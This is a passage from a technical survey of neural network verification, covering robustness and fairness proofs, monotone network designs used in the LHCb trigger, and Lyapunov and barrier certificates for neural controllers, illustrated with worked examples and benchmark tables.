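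In the table, every pixel can change by up to the given amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence is a percentage of the highest value any input can reach. The thresholds are averages over pairs of classes, and each protects against one particular wrong answer.

| Network | Neurons | Change per pixel | Threshold needed | Highest confidence on dataset images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 minutes |
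| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 166 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 minutes |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.1 | 49–50% | 42% | 2.4 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 minutes |

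At a change of 0.1, the average threshold is above the highest confidence on any dataset image, so the guarantee, though true, covers few real images, if any. The search includes every possible array of pixels, so a meaningless pattern can set the threshold. Other changes are easier to guard against. For the 550-neuron MNIST network, the required threshold is 9% for blackening a 5 × 5 square in the corner and about 80% for rotating the image by 10 degrees.

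### Splitting on differences

Bounding the two copies separately loses the relation between them, so newer verifiers also bound the difference between each neuron and its counterpart in the other copy. Suppose the inputs x and x′ to g differ by at most 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each hidden neuron differs from its counterpart by at most 0.1, and the outputs differ by at most 0.2. This bound is far tighter than 4 but still too loose to prove a limit of 0.15.

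SABRE, the verifier from *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, improves such bounds by splitting on the sign of a difference instead of on whether a neuron is active. If x ≥ x′, then ReLU(x) − ReLU(x′) lies in [0, 0.1] and ReLU(−x) − ReLU(−x′) lies in [−0.1, 0], so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds if x ≤ x′, which proves the rule.

The developers tested SABRE on 817 problems that limit how much one output may differ between two nearby inputs. The fifth column counts the problems that an existing tool, RaVeN, settled without splitting, and the last two columns count the further problems that each kind of splitting settled. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

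| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | No splitting | Splitting neurons | Splitting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 minutes | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 minutes | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 minutes | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 minutes | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 minutes | 9 | 24 | 33 |

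RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE's average running time was 21% to 66% of the time limit, depending on the benchmark. Splitting neurons worked better on CIFAR-10, mainly when the two images had to be very close. SABRE is also incomplete, because fixing the sign of every difference does not make the bounds exact.

Only the ACAS Xu problems use the operating ranges of a real system. For images, both inputs must lie in a box of radius 2/256 to 12/256 around one dataset image. VHAGaR handles smaller networks but covers every possible image, so the neuron counts in the two tables are not a fair comparison of the tools.

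### Individual fairness

Individual fairness, in its strictest form, requires that changing only a protected attribute, such as gender or race, never change the decision. If s is the protected attribute and x contains everything else, the specification is

for all x, s and s′, f(x, s) = f(x, s′).

Because x stays fixed, the walk between two classes is impossible here, so a useful classifier can satisfy the rule without a confidence threshold. If "similar" people may also differ slightly in income or age, the walk becomes possible again and the global rule is too strict.

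*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates the proof with a network that makes hiring decisions. Applicants have an interview score from 1 to 5, a gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, so there are 60 possible applicants and 30 pairs that differ only in gender. A robustness verifier applied to the whole range would try to prove that all 60 receive the same decision, but a network with that property would be useless. FairQuant computes separate bounds for women and men. If the bounds prove that both groups receive the same decision throughout a region, every pair in that region is fair. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region. In the example, it first proves fairness for scores of 4 and 5, which cover 12 of the 30 pairs. Another split adds the 6 pairs with a score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include a real violation, in which the network accepts the woman and rejects the man when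 both have a score of 1 and three years of experience.

This approach gives the share of cases proven fair, even when the full specification is false. Kim and colleagues report that FairQuant often finishes in seconds. Fairify, an earlier verifier by Biswas and Rajan, handled only networks of up to about 100 neurons and often timed out after 30 minutes.

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes a check of individual fairness for all inputs. Biswas and Rajan checked 25 classifiers for three tasks, and *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) summarises their results as 19 refuted, 6 undecided and none proved. Checking one person at a time gives better results. *NNV3* (2026), a general verification tool, proved for 87% to 89% of sampled people in a US census dataset that changing the protected attribute would not alter their predicted income class, taking 0.72 to 0.78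 seconds per proof. Like proofs of local robustness, these cover only the inputs checked.

### Training that starts from a fair network

Zhang and Sun reverse the usual order by starting with a network that is provably fair but not yet useful, then trying to preserve fairness as it learns. Fairify proved the starting networks fair for all six of their datasets. The proofs took from 2.3 minutes for a credit dataset to 38.1 minutes for the census data, which Fairify divided into 16,000 pieces. The accuracies ranged from 55.6% to 75.55%. About three quarters of the people in the census data belong to the lower income class, so a network that always predicts that class would match the 75.4% accuracy on that dataset and be perfectly fair.

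During training, the method randomly replaces the protected attribute in the examples. If the attribute has k possible values, the true one stays with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1).

With two values and γ = 0, this is a coin toss. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the average update does not make the output depend on the attribute. They report accurate classifiers that train much faster than with certified training.

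Their theorem is weaker than a proof about the finished network, because it shows only that an update is expected to preserve fairness, and it relies on small steps and large samples. Suppose a network accepts an applicant if x + ws is positive, where s is −1 or 1 and the weight w starts at 0. The random replacement keeps w at 0 on average, but one batch of examples may leave it at 0.001. An applicant with x = 0.0005 is then accepted if s = 1 and rejected if s = −1. The specification doesn't allow even this tiny violation, so a guarantee still requires verifying the network after training.

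### Correlated attributes

A simpler solution is to withhold the protected attribute from the network. The decision then cannot depend on it directly, the proof takes one line, and the running time does not increase. Boetius and Leue therefore call the definition overly simplistic, since withholding the attribute is known not to ensure fairness in practice.

However, other inputs can carry the same information. Suppose 90% of one ethnic group and 10% of another live in one district, and a bank approves exactly the applicants from that district. Changing an applicant's ethnicity but not their address never changes the decision, so the bank's rule satisfies individual fairness. Yet it approves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second.

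A group fairness check, which compares approval rates between groups, would detect this. Approval rates are probabilities, so proving group fairness requires a population model as well as the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Boetius and colleagues that bounds these probabilities by repeatedly splitting the input space, much like the probabilistic proofs for ACAS Xu. If the population model has the wrong share of each group in each district, the proven approval rates will be wrong.

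## Monotone networks: a property built into the weights

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input, while the others stay fixed, never lowers the output. For example, a bank may require that a higher income never lower a credit score. If x holds the inputs that have such a rule and z holds all the others, the specification is

for all x, x′ and z, if x ≤ x′, then f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z),

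where x ≤ x′ means that no coordinate of x exceeds the same coordinate of x′. If an input should only lower the score, as debt should, one can reverse its sign.

A spot check that changes one input at a time can miss violations. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict who would reoffend, using COMPAS records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida. More prior convictions should never lower the predicted risk. For one person, the predicted risk never moved in the wrong direction when any of the four conviction counts changed alone, but it rose when several were lowered together.

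### Non-negative weights

The oldest way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights, a method that *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces to Archer and Wang in 1993. If no weight is negative and the activation function σ never decreases, raising any of a neuron's inputs cannot lower its weighted sum, so it cannot lower σ of that sum either. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. Inputs without a monotonicity requirement can have first-layer weights of either sign.

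Non-negative weights guarantee monotonicity without adding to the running time, and the guarantee survives retraining as long as the weights stay non-negative. With ReLU, however, such a network can express only convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the line segment between any two of their points. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) explains why. The network's only operations are adding convex functions with non-negative weights and taking the larger of 0 and a convex function, and both produce convex functions.

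This excludes the square root on [0, 1], which is monotone but not convex. Suppose a convex network N stays within c of it. Then N(0) is at most c and N(1) is at most 1 + c, so by convexity N(1/4) is at most 1/4 + c. But √(1/4) = 1/2, so N(1/4) must be at least 1/2 − c. Therefore c is at least 1/8, however large the network is. A convex credit score would have to rise at least as much with each extra $1,000 of income as with the one before, although a lender would probably expect it to rise less.

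*On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that these networks cannot compute or even approximate the maximum of several numbers, even though it is convex and monotone. In such a network with two inputs, raising one input adds at least as much to the output when the other is high as when it is low, because the slope of ReLU never falls as its input rises. The maximum behaves the opposite way, since raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 if x₁ = 0 but nothing if x₁ = 1. The network for the maximum in the introduction therefore needs its negative weights.

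### Other activations, maxima and minima

One repair is to use activation functions that level off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if their layers alternate between activations that level off on the left, like ReLU, and activations that level off on the right. The paper proves the same for ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights. Each such layer reverses the order of its inputs, and the next layer restores it. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals the smaller of x and 1, which is increasing but not convex. Older networks used activations that level off on both sides, such as the sigmoid, but these make training more sensitive to the starting weights.

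Min-max networks, which Sill introduced in 1997, compute linear functions with non-negative weights, take the maximum within each group, and then take the minimum over the groups. Both steps preserve monotonicity, and together they can approximate any monotone function. For example, on [0, 1] the smaller of 2x and (2x + 1)/3, plus 1/16, stays within 1/16 of √x, which is closer than any convex function can get. Training is harder because a single linear function determines the output at each input, and only its weights receive a gradient. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), Igel's smooth version from 2024 fixed this. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the idea, passing several maxima through small monotone networks and outputting the minimum of the results.

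### A bounded network plus a linear term

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, allow negative weights throughout. They start with a network g that has a Lipschitz bound λ, a limit on how fast its output can change, and add a linear term for the inputs that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (the sum of those inputs).

Here the size of a change in the input is the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. The slope of g in any single input therefore lies between −λ and λ, and adding the linear term gives f a slope between 0 and 2λ. Suppose λ = 1 and the score falls steeply with income in noisy data. Then g can fall by at most 1 per unit of income, and when it falls at that rate, the linear term adds 1 and f is flat.

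Euclidean length, which the previous section used, would not work as well. Slopes of −1 in two inputs have a Euclidean length of √2, which exceeds the bound of 1. The steepest equal downward slopes allowed are about −0.71, so f would still rise with a slope of 0.29 in each input and could never be flat in both.

To enforce the bound, Kitouni and colleagues rescale any column of weights whose absolute values sum to more than the allowed limit. They replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within a group of neurons. Sorting reorders the values without changing their size, so a network with many layers can still have steep slopes. These networks can approximate every monotone function whose slopes stay below 2λ, although the proof covers a slightly different rescaling rule from the one they use.

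The designer still has to choose consistent rules. If one input is always the negative of another in the training data, requiring the output to rise with both makes the problem ill-posed.

### Selecting particle collisions at CERN

Kitouni and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing beauty or charm quarks. The detector produces about 4 terabytes of data per second, of which the experiment can store about 10 gigabytes (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023, *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*). A two-stage software system called the trigger decides which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest.

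A particle with a beauty quark typically flies about a centimetre before it decays into lighter particles, so the trigger looks for pairs of tracks that meet away from the collision point and have a large momentum perpendicular to the beam. But the largest displacements usually come from background, such as particles that hit the detector material. An ordinary network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject track pairs with these displacements, including those from the longest-lived beauty particles.

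This maximised the number of decays kept but was the wrong choice for physics. The longest-lived particles are often the most interesting to study, and many theories of dark matter predict unknown particles that live longer still, which nobody can include in the training data. The physicists instead required that, all else being equal, more displacement or momentum never lower the score, including outside the range of the training data.

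The first-stage network has four inputs, three layers of width 20 and λ = 2. Kitouni and colleagues compared it with an unconstrained network of the same size. In a simplified version with two inputs, the monotone network kept a few percent fewer decays overall, but its efficiency (the share of true decays kept) became nearly uniform for lifetimes above a few picoseconds. For the full problem, they report a small loss across 24 beauty and 17 charm decays. They expect the real loss to be negligible, because the comparison assumes that the simulated training data are perfect. That is plausible, but they did not measure it on real collisions.

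Monotone decision trees also gave the desired behaviour, but their jagged boundary causes sudden changes in efficiency that are hard to correct for later. The network was four times faster than the decision trees previously planned for the task.

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) reports that LHCb was using the method to select data in 2022. The second stage also uses it, in two larger networks for decays with two or three tracks. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (Schulte, Delaney and colleagues, 2023) sets λ to 1.75 and 2.0 for these networks, small enough that measurement errors cannot change the score much. The two-track network must be monotone in four of its nine inputs. The physicists left the other five unconstrained to avoid biasing the selection.

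The guarantee for individual inputs does not extend to the lifetime, because the networks never receive it as an input. For example, the function x₁ − 2x₂ increases in x₁, but its output falls if x₁ and x₂ rise by the same amount. Delaney and colleagues saw efficiency drop at very large displacements, because other inputs looked more like background there.

The problem grew when the average number of visible collisions per beam crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The trigger now sometimes combines tracks from different collisions, and the result looks like a particle that flew very far. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one simulated decay, the two-track network's efficiency fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each picosecond of lifetime beyond 4. Adding a penalty on the dependence between score and lifetime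 reduced the drop to 1.1 points. The physicists thus needed a soft constraint for the quantity they cared about, as well as a hard constraint on its proxies. They also applied some of the monotonicity rules only to data from 2022 to 2024.

Two newer LHCb networks, which identify muons and electrons, use the Lipschitz bound to limit the effect of detector faults. In simulations reported in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), both networks performed identically to unconstrained ones under normal conditions. When two muon stations were displaced by 20 mm in opposite directions, the bounded network kept 83% of muons, compared with 75% for the unconstrained one. Each network takes less than 1% of the first stage's processor time. The physicists chose the smallest λ, and so the tightest bound, that did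 not reduce accuracy under normal conditions.

### Training first and verifying afterwards

Liu and colleagues train an ordinary ReLU network with unconstrained weights, adding a penalty on negative slopes at randomly sampled inputs. They then try to prove that no slope is negative anywhere in the input range. If the proof fails, they multiply the penalty by 10 and train again.

For a network with one hidden layer, the slope with respect to an input is the sum, over the active neurons, of the weight into each neuron times the weight out of it. Like VHAGaR, the verifier uses a binary variable for each neuron, and searches for the smallest possible slope. In f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the first neuron contributes 1 to the slope when active, and the second contributes −1. The second is active only when x > 0, and then the first is active too. The slope is therefore never below 0, so f is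 monotone despite its negative weight. Because f is not convex, no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute it.

The proof took less than 4 seconds for 100 hidden neurons. Deeper networks are much harder to verify because the slope depends on every path from input to output, and each path needs its own variable. Liu and colleagues say that solvers cannot handle even three hidden layers of 20 neurons within a time limit such as an hour, so they divide deep networks into blocks of two layers and train every block to be monotone. This is enough to make the whole network monotone, but it is stricter than necessary because a monotone network can contain blocks that are not monotone.

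The table compares four methods on public data. The first three columns of results come from Liu and colleagues. The last comes from Nolte and colleagues, who reused the earlier figures for comparison. For blog feedback, the figures are the error in predicting the number of comments on a blog post, so lower is better.

| Task | Non-negative weights | Min-max | Trained, then verified | Bounded network plus linear term |
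|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 67.3% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.1% | 64.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy | 64.7% | 64.3% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Blog feedback, error | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.160 |

Most of the differences are small, but the bounded networks have far fewer parameters. For COMPAS, the bounded network has 37 and the verified network has 23,112. Neither study reports results for an unconstrained neural network on these four tasks, so the table ranks monotone methods but does not show how much monotonicity reduces accuracy. The LHCb comparison is better evidence of that effect.

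Verification suits an already trained network and does not restrict its architecture, but the proof covers only the chosen input range. A third approach, by Sivaraman and colleagues, corrects an ordinary network's answers at prediction time. Nolte and colleagues object that this requires running a solver for every prediction, and that the solver's running time grows steeply with the size of the network and the number of monotone inputs.

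Sometimes the equation that a layer solves already implies monotonicity. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, study a layer that divides a fixed resource among competing consumers. With a total of 2 and one type of consumer, the free amount r might satisfy

r + a × r/(1 + r) = 2,

where a is the number of consumers. The left side rises with both r and a, so r must fall when a rises. If a increases from 2 to 4.5, r falls from 1 to 0.5. This holds at every step of training without any constraint or verifier, but only for problems that have this structure. With several linked resources, it requires a further condition on how they interact.

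### Depth and size

A threshold activation outputs 1 if its input is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that a network with these activations and non-negative weights needs only four layers to approximate any continuous monotone function on [0, 1]^d, where d is the number of inputs. The best earlier construction needed d + 1 layers.

Their network memorises examples. Suppose three applicants with (income, years employed) of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3) have scores of 10, 20 and 30. The first layer compares a new applicant with each example on each input. The second determines which examples the applicant matches or exceeds on both inputs. An applicant at (2, 2) matches or exceeds the first two examples. The last two layers output the highest score among those examples, which is 20. They add up the increases between successive scores, starting from 0 (here 10 + 10), so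 every weight is non-negative. With examples on a fine enough grid, the network approximates the whole function.

Two layers are not enough. Suppose the outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) must be 0 and the output at (1, 1) must be 1. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ receives 2w₁ at (2, 0), 2w₂ at (0, 2) and w₁ + w₂ at (1, 1). Either 2w₁ or 2w₂ is at least as large as w₁ + w₂, so any neuron active at (1, 1) is also active at one of the other two points. The outputs at those two points therefore add up to at least 1, so they cannot both be 0. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether three layers suffice.

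The constant-depth construction can be impractically large. To approximate a function of d inputs with a Euclidean Lipschitz bound L to within an error of ε, it uses (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d neurons. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 39 million neurons for five inputs and 12 quadrillion for ten.

Some of this growth is unavoidable. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that ordinary threshold networks can approximate a certain monotone function to any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons polynomial in d. A threshold network with non-negative weights needs at least e^(d^α) neurons, for some constant α > 0, to stay within 1/2 of the same function everywhere.

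The function's inputs are the probabilities that pairs of points in a graph are connected, and its output is the average value of a quantity that Éva Tardos defined for graphs. Adding a connection never lowers this quantity. Tardos proved that a computer can calculate it efficiently, but that circuits built only from AND and OR gates need exponential size. A threshold neuron with non-negative weights can be replaced by a fairly small circuit of these gates, so a small monotone network would give a small circuit, which Tardos ruled out. Non-monotone intermediate steps can therefore save an enormous amount of computation, even when the final answer is monotone.

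The theorem describes how the required network size grows with d for one specially constructed function, with error measured at the worst input, so it does not imply that a credit score with 28 inputs needs a huge network. It also assumes threshold activations and non-negative weights in every layer, so it does not apply to the LHCb networks or to those that Liu and colleagues verify. Mikulincer and Reichman expect that a proof for sigmoids would need new ideas. The small ordinary network in the theorem approximates a monotone function but may itself decrease slightly in places, so someone would still have to repair it or prove that it is monotone to get the guarantee.

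## Stable controllers: proving what happens over unlimited time

Rules about single answers, like the ones for ACAS Xu, cannot show where a controlled machine ends up after many steps.

Consider a machine whose state is one number x, with a goal of x = 0. Left alone, x grows by half at every step, and the controller adds a push u between −1 and 1:

next x = 1.5x + u.

Let the controller push with u = −x, clipped to [−1, 1]. This is the small ReLU network 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1), and it always pushes towards the goal. From x = 1.9 the state moves to 1.85, 1.775 and 1.66, and eventually reaches the goal. From x = 2.2 it moves to 2.3, 2.45 and 2.675, and never returns, although the controller pushes as hard as it can at every step.

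Small errors can have the same effect. Suppose a network learns to imitate this controller but pushes with −0.9 instead of −1. From x = 1.9, the state then moves to 1.95, 2.025 and 2.14, and keeps growing.

One could compute the set of states the machine can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, notes that tools of this kind work only for a limited number of steps, because their approximation errors compound. In the example, if x starts in [0.8, 1], the true range after two steps is [0.2, 0.25], but interval bounds give [−0.4, 0.85] because they are computed as if the push did not depend on x. After four steps the bounds include states above 2, from which the machine would never return. Better tools use tighter sets, but they too can cover only a limited number of steps.

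### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, much like a measure of energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the example, V(x) = |x| works between −2 and 2:

| x | Push | Next x | V now | V next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.6 | −1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | −1 | 1.85 | 1.9 | 1.85 |
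| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.2 | −1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

For 0 < x ≤ 1, the next state is 0.5x, so V halves. For 1 < x < 2, V changes by 0.5x − 1, which is negative. Negative states behave symmetrically. The machine's region of attraction, the set of states from which it converges to the goal, is the interval strictly between −2 and 2.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use a slightly stronger condition, which makes the general proof short. Choose a box B around the goal and a threshold ρ, and let S be the states in B with V(x) < ρ. For every x in S, the next state x′ must satisfy

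V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is in B,

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Then V(x′) is also below ρ, so x′ is in S, and the same argument applies to the next step and every later one. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, it falls below 1% of that value within 44 steps. Since V is zero only at the goal, the state converges to the goal.

The verifier only has to examine one step from each state in S, and the proof then covers unlimited time. But the stronger condition shrinks the proven region. With κ = 0.1, the example requires 1.5x − 1 ≤ 0.9x, which holds only up to x = 1.67.

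### Barrier functions

Sometimes a machine only has to avoid unsafe states and need not settle anywhere. A barrier function b proves that the machine avoids them if it meets three conditions: b is at most 0 at every starting state, b is positive at every unsafe state, and every step from a state with b ≤ 0 leads to a state with b ≤ 0. Then b never rises above 0, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

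In the example, suppose the machine starts with |x| ≤ 1.5 and must never reach |x| ≥ 2. The function b(x) = |x| − 1.8 satisfies the first two conditions. It also satisfies the third, because a step from x = 1.8 leads to 1.7, and every other state with |x| ≤ 1.8 leads to a state at least as close to the goal as 1.7.

The third condition can also become a rule for single answers. Any controller keeps |x| ≤ 1.8 if its push at each such x lies between −1.8 − 1.5x and 1.8 − 1.5x. At x = 1.8, for instance, the push must be between −4.5 and −0.9. An ordinary verifier can check this rule for any network. VerSAILLE, a method described in *Vancomycert*, derives such a rule from a safety proof about the physical system, so every network that obeys the rule is safe for unlimited time. The method has been demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance.

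### Training the controller and its proof together

For most machines nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so developers train one network as the controller and another as the Lyapunov function. Part of the guarantee can be a hard constraint. Yang and colleagues define

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where x* is the goal, φ is a network, R is a trained matrix, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖ ‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term is never negative, and the second is zero only at the goal, so V has the right sign for any weights. The controller likewise gives exactly the push that holds the machine still when it is at the goal.

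Only the decrease condition remains. The training repeats two steps:

1. Projected gradient descent searches the box for states at which V fails to decrease or the machine leaves the box.
2. The states found join the training data, and both networks change to reduce the violations.

Suppose the controller in the example starts with u = −0.4x. At x = 1 the next state is 1.1, so V(x) = |x| rises by 0.1. Training raises the factor from 0.4, and the violation disappears once the factor exceeds 0.5.

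Training can also remove a violation by raising V(x) above ρ, which puts the state outside the region. It could therefore minimize the loss by shrinking the region until it contains almost nothing, so Yang and colleagues add a penalty for leaving out chosen states. They run α,β-CROWN only after training, whereas earlier methods called a slow solver in every round to find counterexamples.

Earlier methods also required V to decrease throughout the box. Yang and colleagues found that this requirement always left counterexamples for a simulated quadrotor drone, because the controller could not stabilise the drone from every state in the box. Their method requires V to decrease only where V < ρ.

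They also proved stability for controllers that receive only part of the state, which they report had not been done before. One controller receives a pendulum's angle but not its speed, and another flies a drone at constant height using six lidar rays. Another network, the observer, estimates the state from these measurements. The proof must cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of variables.

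Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, report that training both networks from random weights often fails. So they first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller designed for a linear approximation of the machine, then fit V to it, and finally train both together.

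### The region around the goal

The decrease in V shrinks to zero at the goal, so the proof is hardest near there. In the example, take a piece [a, a + w] between 0 and 1. Interval bounds show only that V changes by at most 1.5w − 0.5a, which is negative only if w is less than a third of a. The pieces must therefore get smaller as they approach 0. It takes about 16 to cover the range from 1 down to 0.01 and about 16 more to reach 0.0001, and no finite number can cover the whole range down to 0.

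Developers therefore often leave a small neighbourhood of the goal out of the check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that the proof can then show, under further conditions, that the machine stays near the goal, but not that it converges to it. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) excludes the set where V is below a small threshold, rather than a box. Since V decreases just outside this set, the method can still prove that the machine enters it in finite time and never leaves.

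### Certified training for controllers

Removing individual counterexamples does not make the bounds tight, so the final proof can be slow. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on proven bounds over boxes of states. After each epoch, the method splits the boxes it could not verify, choosing the cut that reduces the loss most. The final verifier then starts from these boxes rather than the whole range. Abstraction-refinement-guided training uses similar splitting for ACAS Xu.

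Both groups use tiny controllers, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. For the drones, V is a quadratic function instead of a network. The table gives region sizes as volumes, in the units of each system's state variables.

| System | State variables | Training, Yang | Proof, Yang | Region, Yang | Training, Shi | Proof, Shi | Region, Shi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 239 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 505 |
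| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 12.4 min | 39 s | 18.3 | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 6.26 | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Drone | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 hours | 3.29 | 1.5 hours | 49 s | 54.4 |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the six-variable drone, certified training adds more training time than it saves in proof time, so the total rises from 1.2 to 1.5 hours. With eight variables, the total falls from 9 hours to 2.8. Without the saved boxes, the verifier did not finish this case within 12 hours.

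Volumes exaggerate the differences between regions when there are many variables. The lidar drone's region is 164 times larger by volume, but that is equivalent to being only about 1.9 times larger in each of eight directions. Similarly, Shi and colleagues prove stability in 88% of the pendulum's box but only about 0.1% of the lidar drone's, which is the volume of a box with sides 43% as long as the original's.

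These guarantees add nothing to the running time, because the machine needs only the controller and not V.

### Disturbances and imperfect models

The proofs above apply to equations with fixed values, such as a drone mass of 0.486 kg. Yang, Shi and their colleagues also replace continuous motion with steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds. If a real drone carries a camera or meets a gust of wind, the proof no longer applies.

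A proof can allow for a disturbance with a known limit. If each step of the example also adds an unknown disturbance d between −0.1 and 0.1, the worst case above x = 1 is 1.5x − 1 + 0.1, which is less than x only when x is below 1.8. Below x = 1, the worst case is 0.5x + 0.1, which is less than x only when x is above 0.2. The edge of the proven region therefore moves from 2 to 1.8, and the machine settles within about 0.2 of the goal instead of reaching it.

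Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train networks for this kind of guarantee in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. For a pendulum with friction and a varying outside force, they proved that the pendulum never leaves a region covering 72% of the box, compared with 23% for LQR and 29% for an earlier neural method. The pendulum settled in 9.7 seconds, which was faster than with LQR (11.4 seconds) but slower than with the earlier neural method (8.5 seconds).

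The same approach covers errors in the model. If x actually grows by a factor of 1.55 instead of 1.5, the error is 0.05x, which stays below 0.1 for x below 2, so the proof with disturbances still holds. But someone has to establish a bound on the model's error. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as strong as that bound, and that their method cannot certify an unknown system.

Learning the model from data does not remove this requirement. In *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, Bae, Roh and Choi (2025) train a model, an observer and a certificate together, and a constraint layer enforces the decrease condition for the learned model. The observer's estimates are therefore guaranteed to approach the true state only if that model is accurate. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a formal proof for a controller learned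 from data, but the system is a levitating iron ball with only three state variables.

### How the cost grows

Wei and colleagues timed their proofs of the decrease condition on one graphics processor, using two-layer Lyapunov networks. They compared their verifier with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that many earlier studies used:

| System | State variables | Their verifier | dReal |
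|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 13 seconds | Over 4 hours |
| Drone | 6 | 8.4 minutes | Over 6 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | Over 12 hours |

The eight-variable system took 68 times as long as the six-variable one, though the systems differ in other ways too. If that growth continued, a twelve-variable system would take about five years.

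The reason is that the verifier splits the state space into boxes, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Wei and colleagues derive worst-case limits. For a cube of volume 1, a function whose slope is at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, simple bounds need on the order of (100√n)ⁿ boxes, or 20,000 for two variables and 4 × 10¹⁹ for eight. If the slope itself changes at a rate of at most 1, bounds that use the slope at each box's centre reduce these numbers to 200 and 4 × 10¹¹, but the growth is still exponential.

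Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, proved that verifying a piecewise linear Lyapunov network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case to prove that there is none. Their tool lists the network's linear regions, over 150 times faster than competing tools, and checks each one exactly.

Training now works on larger systems than verification does. Li and colleagues train controllers for machines that move continuously, for which V must fall at every instant. Their method samples states from both inside and outside the estimated region of attraction, and enlarges the training box as simulated paths leave it. What they could establish depended on the number of variables:

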